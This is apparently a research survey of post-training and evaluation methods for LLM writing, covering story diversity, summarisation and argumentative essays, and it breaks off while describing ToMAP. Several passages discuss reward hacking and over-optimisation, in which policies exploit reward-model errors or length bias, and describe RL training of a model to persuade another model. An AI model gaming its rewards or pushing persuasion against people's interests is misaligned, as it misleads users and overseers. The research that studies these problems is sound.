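| Interns scanning microfilm spot a forgotten covenant protecting their reading room. | A document saves the library |
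| On closing night, one widower brings back his novel, sixty years overdue. | A reader returns a very late book |
| Before doors shut forever, Grandma returns poems she borrowed in 1961. | A reader returns a very late book |

These summaries contain 56 words, 54 of them different, which gives a distinct 1-gram score of 0.96. No pair of neighbouring words occurs twice, so the distinct 2-gram score is 1, the maximum. However, the summaries offer a user only two different plots.

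Embedding distance could detect some of this repetition. Suppose two stories with the same plot are 0.3 apart and two with different plots are 0.5 apart. In a set of five stories where four of the ten pairs share a plot, the mean distance is 0.42. Five stories with different plots but a similar tone and setting could also average 0.42, so the mean alone wouldn't distinguish the two sets.

Grouping stories by plot isn't enough either if they all develop in the same way. *Rethinking Post-training Diversity Collapse* reports that variety in stories' emotional arcs and openings still collapsed after training with methods designed to preserve diversity. Most work on such methods relies on word counts and embeddings to measure diversity. Separate tests are needed to find out whether readers would agree with any of these measures.

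### Why preference training can narrow stories

Lanchantin and colleagues trace the loss of diversity to the training objective. If two stories have the same reward and there is no drift penalty, a policy that always writes the first scores as well as one that alternates between them. The drift penalty helps, but small differences in reward still have large effects. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one story's reward is just 0.3 higher, the factor $\exp(r/\beta)$ from the DPO derivation multiplies its probability relative to the other story's by about 20, even if the difference reflects one group's mild preference.

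Training data can also narrow the range of stories a model writes. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde, 2026) cites earlier work showing that human annotators prefer familiar text. It also describes an investigation that traced one open model's tendency to write about a man called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data.

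*Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (2025) provides some evidence against a general narrowing. It reports that preference training increased variety of wording and sentence structure in creative writing. Testing a model after each training stage can help show which stage caused any narrowing, which comparing only the base and finished models can't do. *Narrative Flattening* (2026) tests one model family's fiction at each stage, from the base model through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning with checkable rewards.

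### Training on unusual good stories

Chung and colleagues changed DPO so that training gives more weight to pairs with an unusual preferred story. If $\ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}$ is the ordinary loss for one pair, the diversified version is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DDPO}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\delta_w\, \ell_{\mathrm{DPO}}(x,y_w,y_l)\right]$$

where $\delta_w$ is the preferred story's deviation after an adjustment. Within each prompt, the adjustment makes the smallest weight zero and the weights add up to the number of stories. Suppose four stories have deviations of 0.3, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.6. Subtracting the smallest and rescaling gives weights of 0, 0, 1 and 3, so training ignores pairs won by either of the first two and counts those won by the last story three times over.

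They made the same change to odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO). ORPO learns from preference pairs without a reference model. One term in its objective makes the preferred text more likely, and the other raises its odds relative to the rejected text. The diversified version weights both terms.

The experiments used two base models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with the WritingPrompts data. A reward model, trained to predict upvotes, scored quality, and the two embedding models measured diversity. Commercial and other instruction-tuned systems, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, had high quality scores but low diversity. Human stories had lower quality scores and far more diversity. The best diversified DPO model, based on Llama, nearly matched the quality of the leading systems and the semantic diversity of the human stories, with slightly less variety of style. Even when asked to make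 each new story very different from the previous ones, GPT-4o produced less diverse stories than the trained models.

There is a circularity in these results, since the embedding models that set the training weights also measured the outcome. Human judgements provide a partial check. Evaluators saw two sets of four stories and chose the set with the best story and the more diverse set:

| Comparison | Best story | More diverse |
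|---|---|---|
| Diversified DPO against GPT-4o | 68% to 24% | 100% to 0% |
| Diversified DPO against ordinary DPO | 50% to 34% | 62% to 26% |

The remaining answers were undecided. The quality difference from ordinary DPO wasn't statistically significant, but both diversity differences were. The evaluators were five of the researchers, who didn't know which system had written each set. They read summaries, so they could compare plots but not prose. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement about diversity was only 0.12 in the comparison with ordinary DPO, but 0.95 in the comparison with GPT-4o. The evidence of greater diversity is therefore much stronger in the comparison with GPT-4o.

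The sample stories suggest that some of the extra diversity from Diversified DPO could come from drifting off topic. For a prompt about a newly made king, GPT-4o wrote four versions of a new leader doubting himself, while the model trained with Diversified DPO wrote about a president, a bear prince, a couple sheltering from a storm and a child who goes diving. The summaries of the last two stories don't mention a ruler, though the full stories may connect with the premise, and the prompt allowed a metaphorical king. A separate score for following the prompt would help to detect this drift.

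The method also needs enough stories per prompt. Quality fell when each prompt had at most four, probably because too many pairs had zero weight. Setting a minimum weight of 0.1 or choosing higher-quality stories as the preferred ones largely fixed the problem but lost some of the added diversity.

### Choosing different preference pairs

Diverse Preference Optimization (DivPO) keeps the DPO loss but changes which responses are paired. For each prompt, the model writes a pool of responses and a reward model scores them. Ordinary DPO often pairs the highest-scoring response with the lowest. DivPO instead pairs the most unusual response from a group near the top with the most typical one from a group near the bottom. A setting $\rho$ controls the width of each group, as a percentage of the score range. At $\rho = 0$, the pairs are the same as in ordinary DPO.

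"Unusual" can mean that the model gave the response a low probability, that its words are rare in the pool, or that a language model picked it as the most different. The low-probability version worked best when Lanchantin and colleagues asked for five keywords for a story with a given title. At $\rho = 30\%$, the DivPO model's keywords were 74.6% more diverse than the DPO model's, and their quality score was 6.4% lower.

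That headline figure comes from lists of keywords, not from stories. To test full stories, the researchers gave each model's keywords to the original Llama model, which wrote a paragraph from each set. The gains were smaller:

| Source of the keywords | Different words in the stories | Quality score |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 765.6 | 0.1609 |
| DPO | 708.1 | 0.1638 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 10\%$ | 736.7 | 0.1625 |
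| DivPO, $\rho = 30\%$ | 814.4 | 0.1600 |
| DivPO, $\rho = 50\%$ | 921.1 | 0.1528 |

At $\rho = 30\%$, the stories written from DivPO's keywords used 15% more distinct words than those written from DPO's, and their quality score was about 2% lower. Full paragraphs share many common words, so a smaller percentage gain is unsurprising. At $\rho = 10\%$, variety was higher than with DPO but still below the original model's. The experiment shows that more varied ideas lead to somewhat more varied paragraphs. It doesn't test whether a DivPO model would write better or more varied stories itself.

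Chung and colleagues compared DivPO with diversified DPO on the Reddit data. DivPO tended to score slightly higher on quality, and diversified DPO had higher diversity. DivPO also discards many responses when it selects pairs, which makes it more expensive when people write the stories.

Other methods change different stages of training. *CreativeInstruct* (Sahu, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin, 2026) trains a model to insert a special marker that opens a more creative passage. Annotators rated its stories as more creative than those of ordinary post-trained models in 70.3% of cases. DIVLM, the method in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026), trains a base model further on varied creative writing before using reinforcement learning, on the grounds that reinforcement learning depends on what the base model can already do.

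### Rewarding novelty or better judgement

Sun and colleagues add a reward for curiosity to RLHF. A small network predicts how the model's internal representation of the text will change after the next token. Its error serves as a novelty reward, which shrinks as the network trains on similar passages. The policy gets this reward only when it chooses a token other than the most likely one.

Tests of the curiosity reward covered Reddit summaries and general instructions, but not stories. On summaries by a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, ordinary RLHF reduced the distinct n-gram score from 0.404 to 0.213, and the curiosity reward raised it to 0.284. Average similarity of meaning rose from 0.538 to 0.702 under RLHF and fell only to 0.672 with the curiosity reward. The method therefore recovered about 37% of the lost variety in wording but only 18% of the lost variety in meaning. The reward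 model's score rose slightly, from 0.90 to 0.95. A story test would need to check whether the method also makes plots more varied.

Li and colleagues aim for better stories and don't set diversity as a goal. They trained a generative reward model, which, unlike an ordinary reward model, writes an analysis before choosing between two stories. They trained it on professional screenwriters' comparisons of more than 4,000 pairs of stories, along with pairs labelled by agreement among strong language models. It agreed with screenwriters on 68.3% of 500 test pairs, compared with 54.1% for a conventional reward model of the same size and 50% expected by chance.

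They then used the reward model with GRPO to train a 72-billion-parameter story model. In each group of stories, one chosen at random acts as the reference, and each of the others earns +1 if the reward model ranks it above the reference and −1 otherwise. In human comparisons on 300 new prompts, the trained model's stories won 72.4% of the time and lost 17.5% of the time against stories from the model before reinforcement learning. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, they won 59.1% and lost 25.4%.

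The wins are good evidence of higher quality on this task, at least for readers with similar tastes. They don't show whether variety changed. The reward compares a story with one other from the same group and gives no credit for being different, so the policy could learn to write minor variations on one successful approach. Sampling several continuations from each outline would test this.

### Repeated names

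Some repetition is visible only across many stories. A judge who reads one good story about a librarian called Elara has no reason to mark the name down, but a reader who meets Elara in every fifth story will notice. Mozo Quesada and colleagues measure this kind of sameness by the chance that two randomly chosen characters share a name:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

Here $N$ is the number of named characters and $c_i$ is the number with name $i$. They call it the Slop Ratio. If 20 of 100 characters are called Elara and the other 80 all have different names, the ratio is $(20 \times 19)/(100 \times 99)$, or 3.8%. The same formula works for anything countable. In the five library stories, the chance that two share a plot is $(3 \times 2 + 2 \times 1)/(5 \times 4)$, or 40%.

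The study covers 44,782 stories in four languages by 20 models. Each model received five pictures or words to include in order, and a language model extracted the characters' names. Without any intervention, two characters shared a name 7.3% of the time on average, about as often as if each model chose from 14 equally common names. In French, 16.6% of generated characters were named *Leo*, compared with 0.7% of births in the civil register.

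Asking the models to avoid clichéd names had no significant effect. Banning each model's 20 favourite names reduced repetition overall, but new favourites emerged, such as *Hemlock*, which one model used 44 times. A score based on a fixed list of overused names would have missed these new favourites, whereas the Slop Ratio does not use a list.

The most effective method has the model write a story with blanks for the names, then propose five sets of names with a probability for each. A program checks how common each name is in the model's original stories and in the current batch, then chooses the most probable set in which every name accounts for less than 2% of characters. This reduced the average chance of a shared name to 0.4%, but used 3.3 times as many tokens as usual.

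General measures of diversity barely changed. The distinct 2-gram score stayed within 0.008 of its original value because names are a tiny share of a story's words. Three readers, one of them the first author, compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one. They found no significant difference in creativity, in which story they would rather read or in how natural the names seemed. The test had only 12 pairs for each comparison of methods, so it could have missed a real difference. Even a large drop in repetition across a collection can be hard to detect when readers compare only two stories at a time.

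### Interpreting a gain on stories

Alignment papers sometimes report creative writing as a single column in a table of benchmarks. *SPARD* (Zhi, Zhou et al., 2026) adjusts the weights of several rewards during training according to how fast the policy is improving on each. This method raised a 7-billion-parameter model's creative writing score from 48.09 to 52.49, compared with 50.49 for DPO. Such a gain is stronger evidence of better stories if the evaluation includes several samples per prompt, a diversity measure not used in training, and a check that the stories answer the prompt.

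Even then, the gain applies to the kind of story in the test. Poems and song lyrics are different forms, so *Multi-Genre Collection* provides 50,000 examples in 13 creative genres. Continuing an outlined novel and inventing a story from a title are also different enough to score separately.

Results on a story task are also very weak evidence about factual writing, because training a policy to prefer the less common of two good plots doesn't teach it to leave things out or keep to a source.

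## Summarisation as a test task

A summary has to leave out most of its source and add nothing new, so it tests two skills that writing a story hardly requires. Readers can check a summary against its source, so *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* (2026) uses summaries to study hallucinations (statements the source doesn't support).

Summarisation is also a practical test task because the outputs are short enough for people to compare many of them, and researchers have had a large public set of labelled comparisons since 2020. The choice of which facts to include in the limited space is still a matter of preference.

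### Reddit posts and news articles

The two most common datasets are TL;DR (short for "too long; didn't read") and CNN/DailyMail. TL;DR consists of Reddit posts with summaries written by the posters. The usual version comes from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020), which started with about 3 million posts, removed duplicates and posts from forums that a general reader wouldn't understand, and kept 123,169. CNN/DailyMail pairs news articles with the bullet-point "highlights" from the news sites.

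| | TL;DR | CNN/DailyMail |
|---|---|---|
| Source text | Posts of at most 512 tokens | News articles, more than twice as long as the posts |
| Reference summary | The poster's own, 24 to 48 tokens | Website highlights, about 314 characters on average |
| Copying sentences from the source | Works badly | Works very well |
| Main weakness | About two thirds of posts concern relationships | References often omit or add facts |

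On the news data, Stiennon and colleagues' labellers gave the first three sentences of an article an average score of 6.23 out of 7, and the reference summary 5.54. The opening sentences were about 50% longer than the references, but the researchers estimated that the opening sentences would still score 5.68 at the same length. In a sample of 143 comparisons, they found 20 in which a labeller had preferred the opening sentences by at least three points. In 13 of those, the reference left out a key point, often because the references were written for readers who had seen the headline, which the dataset doesn't include. In 10 of the 20, the reference contained information that wasn't in the article.

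A policy that learned to imitate such references would learn to invent facts, and a word-overlap score like ROUGE could reward it. However, the researchers trained on Reddit posts instead mainly because copying sentences from the article works so well on the news data. The human summaries in TL;DR, the Reddit dataset, are notes that people added to their own posts. Labellers gave only 23% of them the top mark for overall quality, so beating them is not a high standard either.

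### The 2020 experiment

Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI first fine-tuned language models with 1.3 and 6.7 billion parameters on the TL;DR summaries. They then paid labellers to compare pairs of summaries drawn from the references, the fine-tuned models and successive versions of the policy. Before seeing the post, each labeller wrote down what the summaries seemed to mean, because an ambiguous phrase is easy to miss once you know the story. They collected 64,832 comparisons. On one subset, labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, while the researchers agreed with each other 73% of the time.

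The researchers trained the reward model on the comparisons using the Bradley-Terry loss, then shifted its scores so that the reference summaries averaged zero. They then used PPO to train the policy on a million episodes, each consisting of one summary and one reward, with a penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model. This took about 320 GPU-days for the larger policy.

Labellers preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter policy's summaries to the references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model ten times larger that was trained only on demonstrations. The figure for the 6.7-billion-parameter policy was about 70%. Labellers gave 45% of its summaries the top mark for overall quality, compared with 20% for the fine-tuned model it started from. The summaries improved most in how much of the important content they included.

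The same project produced an early over-optimisation curve with human judges. The researchers trained several policies against an earlier reward model, each with a different drift penalty. As the penalty weakened, human preference for the summaries rose and then fell, while the reward model predicted continued improvement. OpenAI's *learning to summarize with human feedback*, a shorter account of the work, quotes an over-optimised summary of a post by a 28-year-old man asking whether it is too late to take up gymnastics. It begins "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". The summary includes a lot of content but is hard to read and partly false.

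ROUGE was a worse target than the reward models. When the researchers used it to pick the best of N samples, quality peaked earlier and much lower. ROUGE also agreed with labellers about 57% of the time on summaries from the fine-tuned models, but only about 50% of the time on summaries from the trained policy, which is no better than chance. A scorer validated on weaker systems can therefore stop working on the systems that a new method produces.

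### Separating quality from length

The labellers tended to prefer longer summaries, and the policies learned to write up to the length limit. The reward model also favoured longer summaries. When people improved a summary by making it longer, the larger reward model scored the new version higher 89% of the time, about as often as human judges preferred it. When they improved it by making it shorter, human judges preferred the new version about 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% or 66% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

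To correct for this, Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to the comparisons, using the identity of each policy and the ratio of the summaries' lengths. In symbols, for summaries by policies A and B,

$$\log\frac{P(\text{A beats B})}{P(\text{B beats A})} = q_A - q_B + \gamma \log\frac{L_A}{L_B}$$

where $L_A$ and $L_B$ are the lengths, $q_A$ and $q_B$ are what remains of each policy's quality once length is accounted for, and $\gamma$ is the strength of the length effect. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the two policies are otherwise equal. A summary that is 25% longer would then win about 56% of the time. Setting the lengths equal removes the last term and gives an adjusted win rate. For the 6.7-billion-parameter policy, the adjustment lowered the win rate from 70% to 65%, so a quarter of its lead over an even split disappeared. Length explained more of its advantage over the fine-tuned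 model, about a third.

The regression only works well if the systems' lengths overlap. Otherwise it has to extrapolate how readers would judge summaries that neither system wrote, which is one reason the researchers kept only references of 24 to 48 tokens. The regression also removes credit for useful length. If the longer summary of the council report wins because it includes one more reason for closing the library, the adjustment treats part of that win as bias. It makes sense to report both the adjusted and raw win rates, since the raw rate describes the summaries users would get.

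Giving every system the same word limit is simpler, but models don't always obey it. *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model* (2025) reports summaries of 1 to 904 words under a 100-word limit, though the larger Qwen2.5 models kept closer to it. In *Preserving What Matters* (2026), Fahimi, Pottanigari and colleagues asked five models to compress several related documents into 100 words, and the model that broke the limit most often received the highest overall score from a language-model judge. A suite should therefore count the words itself and fail overlong summaries, or at least report how many summaries were overlong. The regression is still useful after this check, because summaries of 24 and 48 tokens would both pass a 48-token limit.

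### Coverage, faithfulness, conciseness and density

A single preference label doesn't always show which quality decided it. In one of Stiennon and colleagues' examples, a woman writes about her anxiety over shopping for a wedding dress. One summary covers her worries broadly but attributes to her a doubt she never expressed. The other is accurate but mentions only her fear of crying and offending her future mother-in-law. Four labellers chose the inaccurate summary and three chose the accurate one. The researchers picked this case because it was hard, but training on its majority label would reward a policy for the error.

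Separate measures avoid this by comparing lists of facts. Suppose the council report has five key facts: the council plans to close the library in June, the roof needs £400,000 of repairs, visits have fallen by a third, closure would save £90,000 a year, and a mobile library will replace the building. Here are two summaries:

- **A:** The council plans to close the library in June because the roof needs £400,000 of repairs and visits have fallen by a third.
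- **B:** This report discusses the future of the library. The council plans to close it in June, which would save £90,000 a year. The roof needs £400,000 of repairs, and visits have fallen by a third. A mobile library will replace it. Staff are heartbroken.

Summary A makes three statements in 23 words, and summary B makes seven in 44. B's opening statement is true but contains no key fact, and B also describes how the staff feel, which the report doesn't mention.

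| Measure | How to calculate it | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Key facts included, divided by key facts in the source | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/5 = 1.00 |
| Faithfulness | Supported statements, divided by all statements | 3/3 = 1.00 | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Conciseness | Statements that carry a key fact, divided by all statements | 3/3 = 1.00 | 5/7 = 0.71 |
| Information density | Key facts included per ten words | 1.3 | 1.1 |

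Conciseness and density usually move together, but not always. If A took 40 words to make its three statements, its density would fall to 0.75 but its conciseness would still be 1.00. Density is also easy to raise by leaving things out, so a high density score means little unless coverage is also high. For example, "Library closes in June" has a density of 2.5 but a coverage of 0.20.

All of these scores except faithfulness depend on who chose the key facts. If another reader thought the mobile library was a minor detail, A's coverage would rise to 0.75. Choosing the facts before anyone sees a summary at least stops the choice from favouring one system.

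Fahimi and colleagues do this with a language model, which labels each fact in the source as a main point or a supporting detail. Their Fact Preservation Score rewards main points and penalises details:

$$\mathrm{FPS} = \frac{M_s}{M_c}\left(1 - \frac{S_s}{S_c}\right)$$

Here the summary includes $M_s$ of the source's $M_c$ main facts and $S_s$ of its $S_c$ supporting facts. A summary that copied the whole report would score zero, whereas the relevance formula by Deng and colleagues would give it nearly full marks. The penalty for including supporting facts is severe, though. If the report had ten supporting facts, a summary with all five main facts and four supporting facts would score 0.60, the same as summary A, which has three main facts and no supporting facts. Many readers would prefer the fuller summary.

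### How dense a summary can become

*From Sparse to Dense* (Adams, Fabbri and colleagues, 2023) tested how much information readers want in a summary of fixed length. Its method, Chain of Density, uses a single prompt to have GPT-4 write five summaries of an article, all the same length. The first is about 80 words long and deliberately vague and full of filler. For each later summary, the model finds one to three entities (specific items such as people, places or organisations) that are in the article but missing from the previous summary, and rewrites that summary to include them without dropping any earlier ones.

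The researchers ran the prompt on 100 CNN/DailyMail articles. Four of the researchers read the five summaries of each article in random order and picked the best, and GPT-4 separately rated coherence from 1 to 5.

| Step | Tokens | Entities per token | First-place votes | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72 | 0.089 | 8.3% | 4.96 |
| 2 | 67 | 0.129 | 30.8% | 4.92 |
| 3 | 67 | 0.148 | 23.0% | 4.84 |
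| 4 | 69 | 0.158 | 22.5% | 4.75 |
| 5 | 72 | 0.167 | 15.5% | 4.61 |

The second summary received the most votes, but 61% of the votes went to the third or later summaries. Adams and colleagues infer a preferred density of about 0.15 entities per token from the middle of this distribution. Summaries from an ordinary GPT-4 prompt had a density of 0.122, and the human references had 0.151. The match with the references only weakly supports 0.15 as a target, given what Stiennon and colleagues found when they read CNN/DailyMail references closely.

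The fall in votes at the fifth step suggests that density starts to make summaries worse at around 0.16, but there is no sharp limit. GPT-4's coherence ratings fall from the start. Whether an addition helps also depends on what it displaces. In a report of a football match, naming the opposing team and its scorers improved the summary. In a report about a hacked television network, extra details about the network led to the clumsy phrase "under a cyberattack confirmed by director Yves Bigot", and the reader preferred the sparser version.

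The four readers agreed only slightly more than chance would produce (0.112, where 1 is perfect agreement). The first summary was also bound to do badly because the prompt asked for filler. The experiment is good evidence that readers dislike vague summaries, but weaker evidence about how dense the best summaries should be. Entities per token would be easy to exploit as a training reward, because a list of names has a very high density.

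### Training methods since 2020

Other groups have reused the task with fewer resources. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) describes a method that learns from written comments instead of comparisons. With 100 comments, its summaries won 51% of comparisons with human-written ones, against 44% for a model fine-tuned on its own first drafts. Each figure has an uncertainty of 5 points, so the difference could be due to chance, but the method also won 57% of direct comparisons with that baseline. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) rebuilt the TL;DR experiment from scratch with the open Pythia models and documented more than 20 details that affect the result. Its 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models outperformed OpenAI's released 1.3-billion-parameter model when GPT-3.5 judged the summaries.

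TL;DR is still a common test for over-optimisation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Ono, Ackermann and colleagues, 2026) uses it to test a variant of GRPO. Since GRPO credits each summary relative to its group's average, a small error in the reward model can make training favour a summary that it should discourage. For each summary, the researchers calculate how much the reward model's last layer would have to change to cause this reversal. If that amount is $\Delta$ and $\epsilon$ is the size of error they want to guard against, they multiply the update by $1 - \epsilon/\Delta$. A summary with $\Delta = 4\epsilon$ keeps three quarters of its update, and one with $\Delta = \epsilon$ has no effect. The method had a higher win rate than the other methods in most tests on TL;DR and on AlpacaFarm, a benchmark of general instructions. A "gold" reward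 model judged the outputs, as in Gao and colleagues' experiments, so the result shows that the method resists one model's errors, but not necessarily that people would find its summaries better.

Ding and colleagues report that their search method raised the average reward of Llama3-8B's summaries from 1.89 to 2.19, an improvement of 15.9%. That percentage is hard to interpret if the scorer is a Bradley-Terry reward model, because only differences between such scores are meaningful. Adding 10 to every score would leave the difference at 0.30 but reduce the percentage to 2.5%. A difference of 0.30 would correspond to winning about 57% of comparisons, which is a more useful figure to report.

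Several newer methods reward particular qualities directly. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, use FineSurE, an evaluator that matches a summary against key facts from the source and scores its completeness (coverage) and conciseness. For each document, they rank $K$ candidate summaries from best to worst and minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{j>k}\max\big(0,\; s_j - s_k + \lambda(j-k)\big)$$

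where $s_k$ is the average log-probability per token that the model gives to the candidate ranked $k$. The loss is zero once the model finds every better summary more likely than every worse one by a sufficient margin. Adding the two quality scores isn't enough for the ranking, because a summary with 0.9 for completeness and 0.1 for conciseness ties with one that has 0.5 for both. When the prompt asks for balance, they therefore subtract a penalty proportional to the gap between the scores. Other prompts ask for more completeness or more conciseness. They report quality comparable to that of leading summarisers, plus control over the trade-off, but the same kind of automatic score guides the training and measures the result.

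*SUMONE* (2026) tests a summary by what a reader could recover from it. It is a summariser for the memory of AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks and have to condense their own history. Its training hides blocks of the history and has a second model, whose parameters stay fixed, reconstruct them. A judge scores each reconstruction for precision (how much of it is right) and recall (how much of the original it recovers). The reward for a summary $S$ is

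$$R(S) = Q(S) - \lambda\frac{|S|}{L_{\max}}$$

where $Q$ is the average of precision plus recall and $L_{\max}$ is the largest permitted length. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a maximum of 200 words, going from 50 words to 100 costs 0.125, so the extra words must raise $Q$ by more than that. Without the penalty, the best strategy would be to keep nearly everything.

*Topic-Guided Reinforcement Learning with LLMs for Enhancing Multi-Document Summarization* (2025) similarly combines a topic-matching reward with a length reward, and trains with GRPO. *MaxIM* (2026) deals with a different length problem. Its policy updates a summary as new information arrives and earns a reward at every update, so it could earn more by making the task last longer. The method subtracts a baseline so that a summary of ordinary quality earns zero reward. It also gives less weight to consistency than to whether the summary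 contains enough information for later steps.

### Faithfulness checkers and room for improvement

Scoring faithfulness on thousands of summaries requires an automatic checker. Some checkers give the whole summary one score, while others mark the exact words that the source doesn't support. *SHAM-Bench* (2026) tests the second kind on nine sets of human-labelled texts. One source, FaithBench, has 750 summaries of 75 passages by ten models, and its annotators label suspect words as unwanted, benign or questionable. The benign label presumably covers harmless additions, such as calling a library a public building when the source doesn't. A suite's designers have to decide whether these count as errors, since the choice changes the score. The human labels can also be wrong, and *Do Benchmarks Underestimate LLM Performance?* warns against treating them as fixed truth.

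Faithfulness scores still distinguish small models from larger ones. In *Hallucination Detection and Evaluation of Large Language Model*, the Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters hallucinated more than larger ones. Stronger models now score almost the same as each other on the usual measures. Fahimi and colleagues had GPT-4.1 rate five models' summaries of scientific papers, government reports and patents on a ten-point scale, where higher means less hallucination. Every model averaged at least 9.972 on every dataset. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so scores are unlikely to vary more among newer ones.

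A tighter limit seems to restore the differences, but partly because the judge made a mistake. When the same researchers had models compress groups of documents into 100 words, overall scores fell from 9.1–9.4 to 4.2–6.8, and the hallucination score dropped by about 5 points. The hallucination drop overstated how much the models invented, because the judge compared each short summary with a much longer reference and treated omitted details as fabrications.

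Models differ more on measures of which facts a summary keeps than on measures of hallucination. On 445 contracts summarised by eight models, the hallucination averages differed by only 0.002 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the Fact Preservation Score ranged from 0.16 for GPT-4o to 0.50 for GPT-4.1-mini. A wide range doesn't prove that a measure tracks quality, and Fahimi and colleagues haven't yet compared these scores with readers' preferences. On a second dataset, of screenshots from bug reports, seven of the eight models had a higher Fact Preservation Score than the human-written summaries. Either those models choose facts better than people do, or the score rewards something the human writers weren't trying to achieve.

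## Argumentative writing as a test task

An essay can fail even if every statement in it is true, because the statements may not support its conclusion. Argumentative writing therefore tests the ability to choose and arrange reasons so that they support a claim, which stories and summaries hardly test.

### The parts of an argument

The policy receives a proposition and a stance, and writes a text that defends the stance. Hu (2026), in *ARGUS*, expresses this as

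$$y = \mathcal{M}(x, s), \qquad s \in \{\text{support}, \text{refute}\}$$

where $x$ is the proposition, $s$ the stance, $\mathcal{M}$ the writing system and $y$ the essay. The proposition may be a single sentence or somebody's whole opinion piece, which the essay then has to answer.

Suppose the proposition is "The council should close the library" and the stance is "refute". The essay might contain these parts:

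| Part | What it does | In the library essay |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States the position | The council should keep the library open. |
| Premise | Gives a reason for the claim | The fall in visits doesn't show that people have stopped needing the library. |
| Evidence | Backs the premise with a fact that a reader can check | Visits fell by a third in the year the council ended Saturday opening. |
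| Warrant | Connects the evidence to the premise | People who work or study on weekdays can't visit a library that only opens then. |
| Rebuttal | Answers an objection | A mobile library will come instead, but a van has no desks where pupils can do homework. |

Writers often don't state the warrant, the assumption that links evidence to a claim, so a weak one is easy to miss. For example, an essay might cite a council's report that visits fell and argue that the loss of Saturday opening caused the drop. If weekday visits fell just as steeply, the evidence is still true, but the loss of Saturday opening can't explain the drop. A checker that only compares the essay's statements with the report would not detect this flaw.

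### Dimensions of argument quality

Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues (2017), in *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language*, divided argument quality into three main dimensions. *Towards a Perspectivist Turn in Argument Quality Assessment* (2025) calls this the most commonly adopted scheme.

| Dimension | Main question | Narrower qualities |
|---|---|---|
| Logical (cogency) | Do the premises justify the conclusion? | Acceptable, relevant and sufficient premises |
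| Rhetorical (effectiveness) | Does the argument persuade its audience? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Dialectical (reasonableness) | Does it help to settle the disagreement? | Acceptable to raise in the debate, relevant to reaching agreement, sufficient treatment of both sides |

The three main dimensions, their eleven narrower qualities and overall quality make 15 scores. A moving letter from a pupil who loves the library might score well on effectiveness but badly on cogency. The rebuttal about the van mainly raises the reasonableness score, because it responds to the council's own proposal.

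In *Intrinsic Quality Assessment of Arguments* (2020), three of the researchers tested the scheme by scoring 320 posts from online debates on 16 topics, from 1 (low) to 3 (high). Their agreement ranged from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality, where 1 is perfect. They often disagreed even though they had helped write the definitions, and they agreed more about overall quality than about any single aspect of it. Splitting quality into rubric items therefore doesn't guarantee more consistent labels.

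*Rhetoric, Logic, and Dialectic* (2020) extended the approach to 5,285 arguments from three domains. Some disagreement about argument quality is probably unavoidable, since readers' backgrounds, experiences and values affect which arguments they find good. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) has language models compare pairs of arguments on the same topic along each main dimension of quality.

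### Where the arguments come from

Much of the data comes from the Reddit forum ChangeMyView, where users post an opinion for others to challenge and can award a "delta" to a reply that changed their view. Other readers can vote replies up or down. The debate site iDebate has short propositions on a wide range of subjects and is one of the four sites used to build args.me, a collection of more than 380,000 arguments. Newspaper opinion articles also provide polished examples.

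The labels from these sources measure different things:

| Source | Label | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| ChangeMyView | Delta | One person's statement that a reply changed their view |
| ChangeMyView | Votes | Approval from other readers, who may have agreed already |
| iDebate and similar sites | For or against | The side an argument takes, which says nothing about quality |
| Opinion articles | Publication | An editor's choice, which may also depend on the author's name and the week's news |
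| The 2017 expert ratings | Scores from 1 to 3 | Three specialists' judgement of the text |

Of these, a delta comes closest to measuring persuasion, but it comes from someone who had asked for opposing views. A team could build preference pairs by matching a reply that earned a delta with one that didn't, but some of the replies without a delta would be good arguments that arrived after the poster had changed their mind.

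### ToMAP: training a model to persuade

A model can also generate its own training signal by arguing with another model. In *ToMAP*, Han, Liu and You (2026) used PPO to train 3-billion-parameter persuaders this way. The persuader tries to win over a "persuadee", a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model prompted to start with the opposite opinion.

After each exchange, the persuadee rates its agreement with the claim $Q$ from 0 to 4. Language models sometimes agree with a claim and also with its opposite, so the persuadee rates the opposite claim too. If the two ratings are $a_Q$ and $a_{\neg Q}$, the agreement score is

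$$S = 0.5 + \frac{a_Q - a_{\neg Q}}{8}$$

which lies between 0 and 1. The persuasion reward is the share of the possible change that the argument achieved:

$$r_{\text{persuade}} = \begin{cases} \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{1 - S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if agreement rose or stayed the same} \\[2ex] \dfrac{S_{\text{after}} - S_{\text{before}}}{S_{\text{before}}} & \text{if it fell} \end{cases}$$

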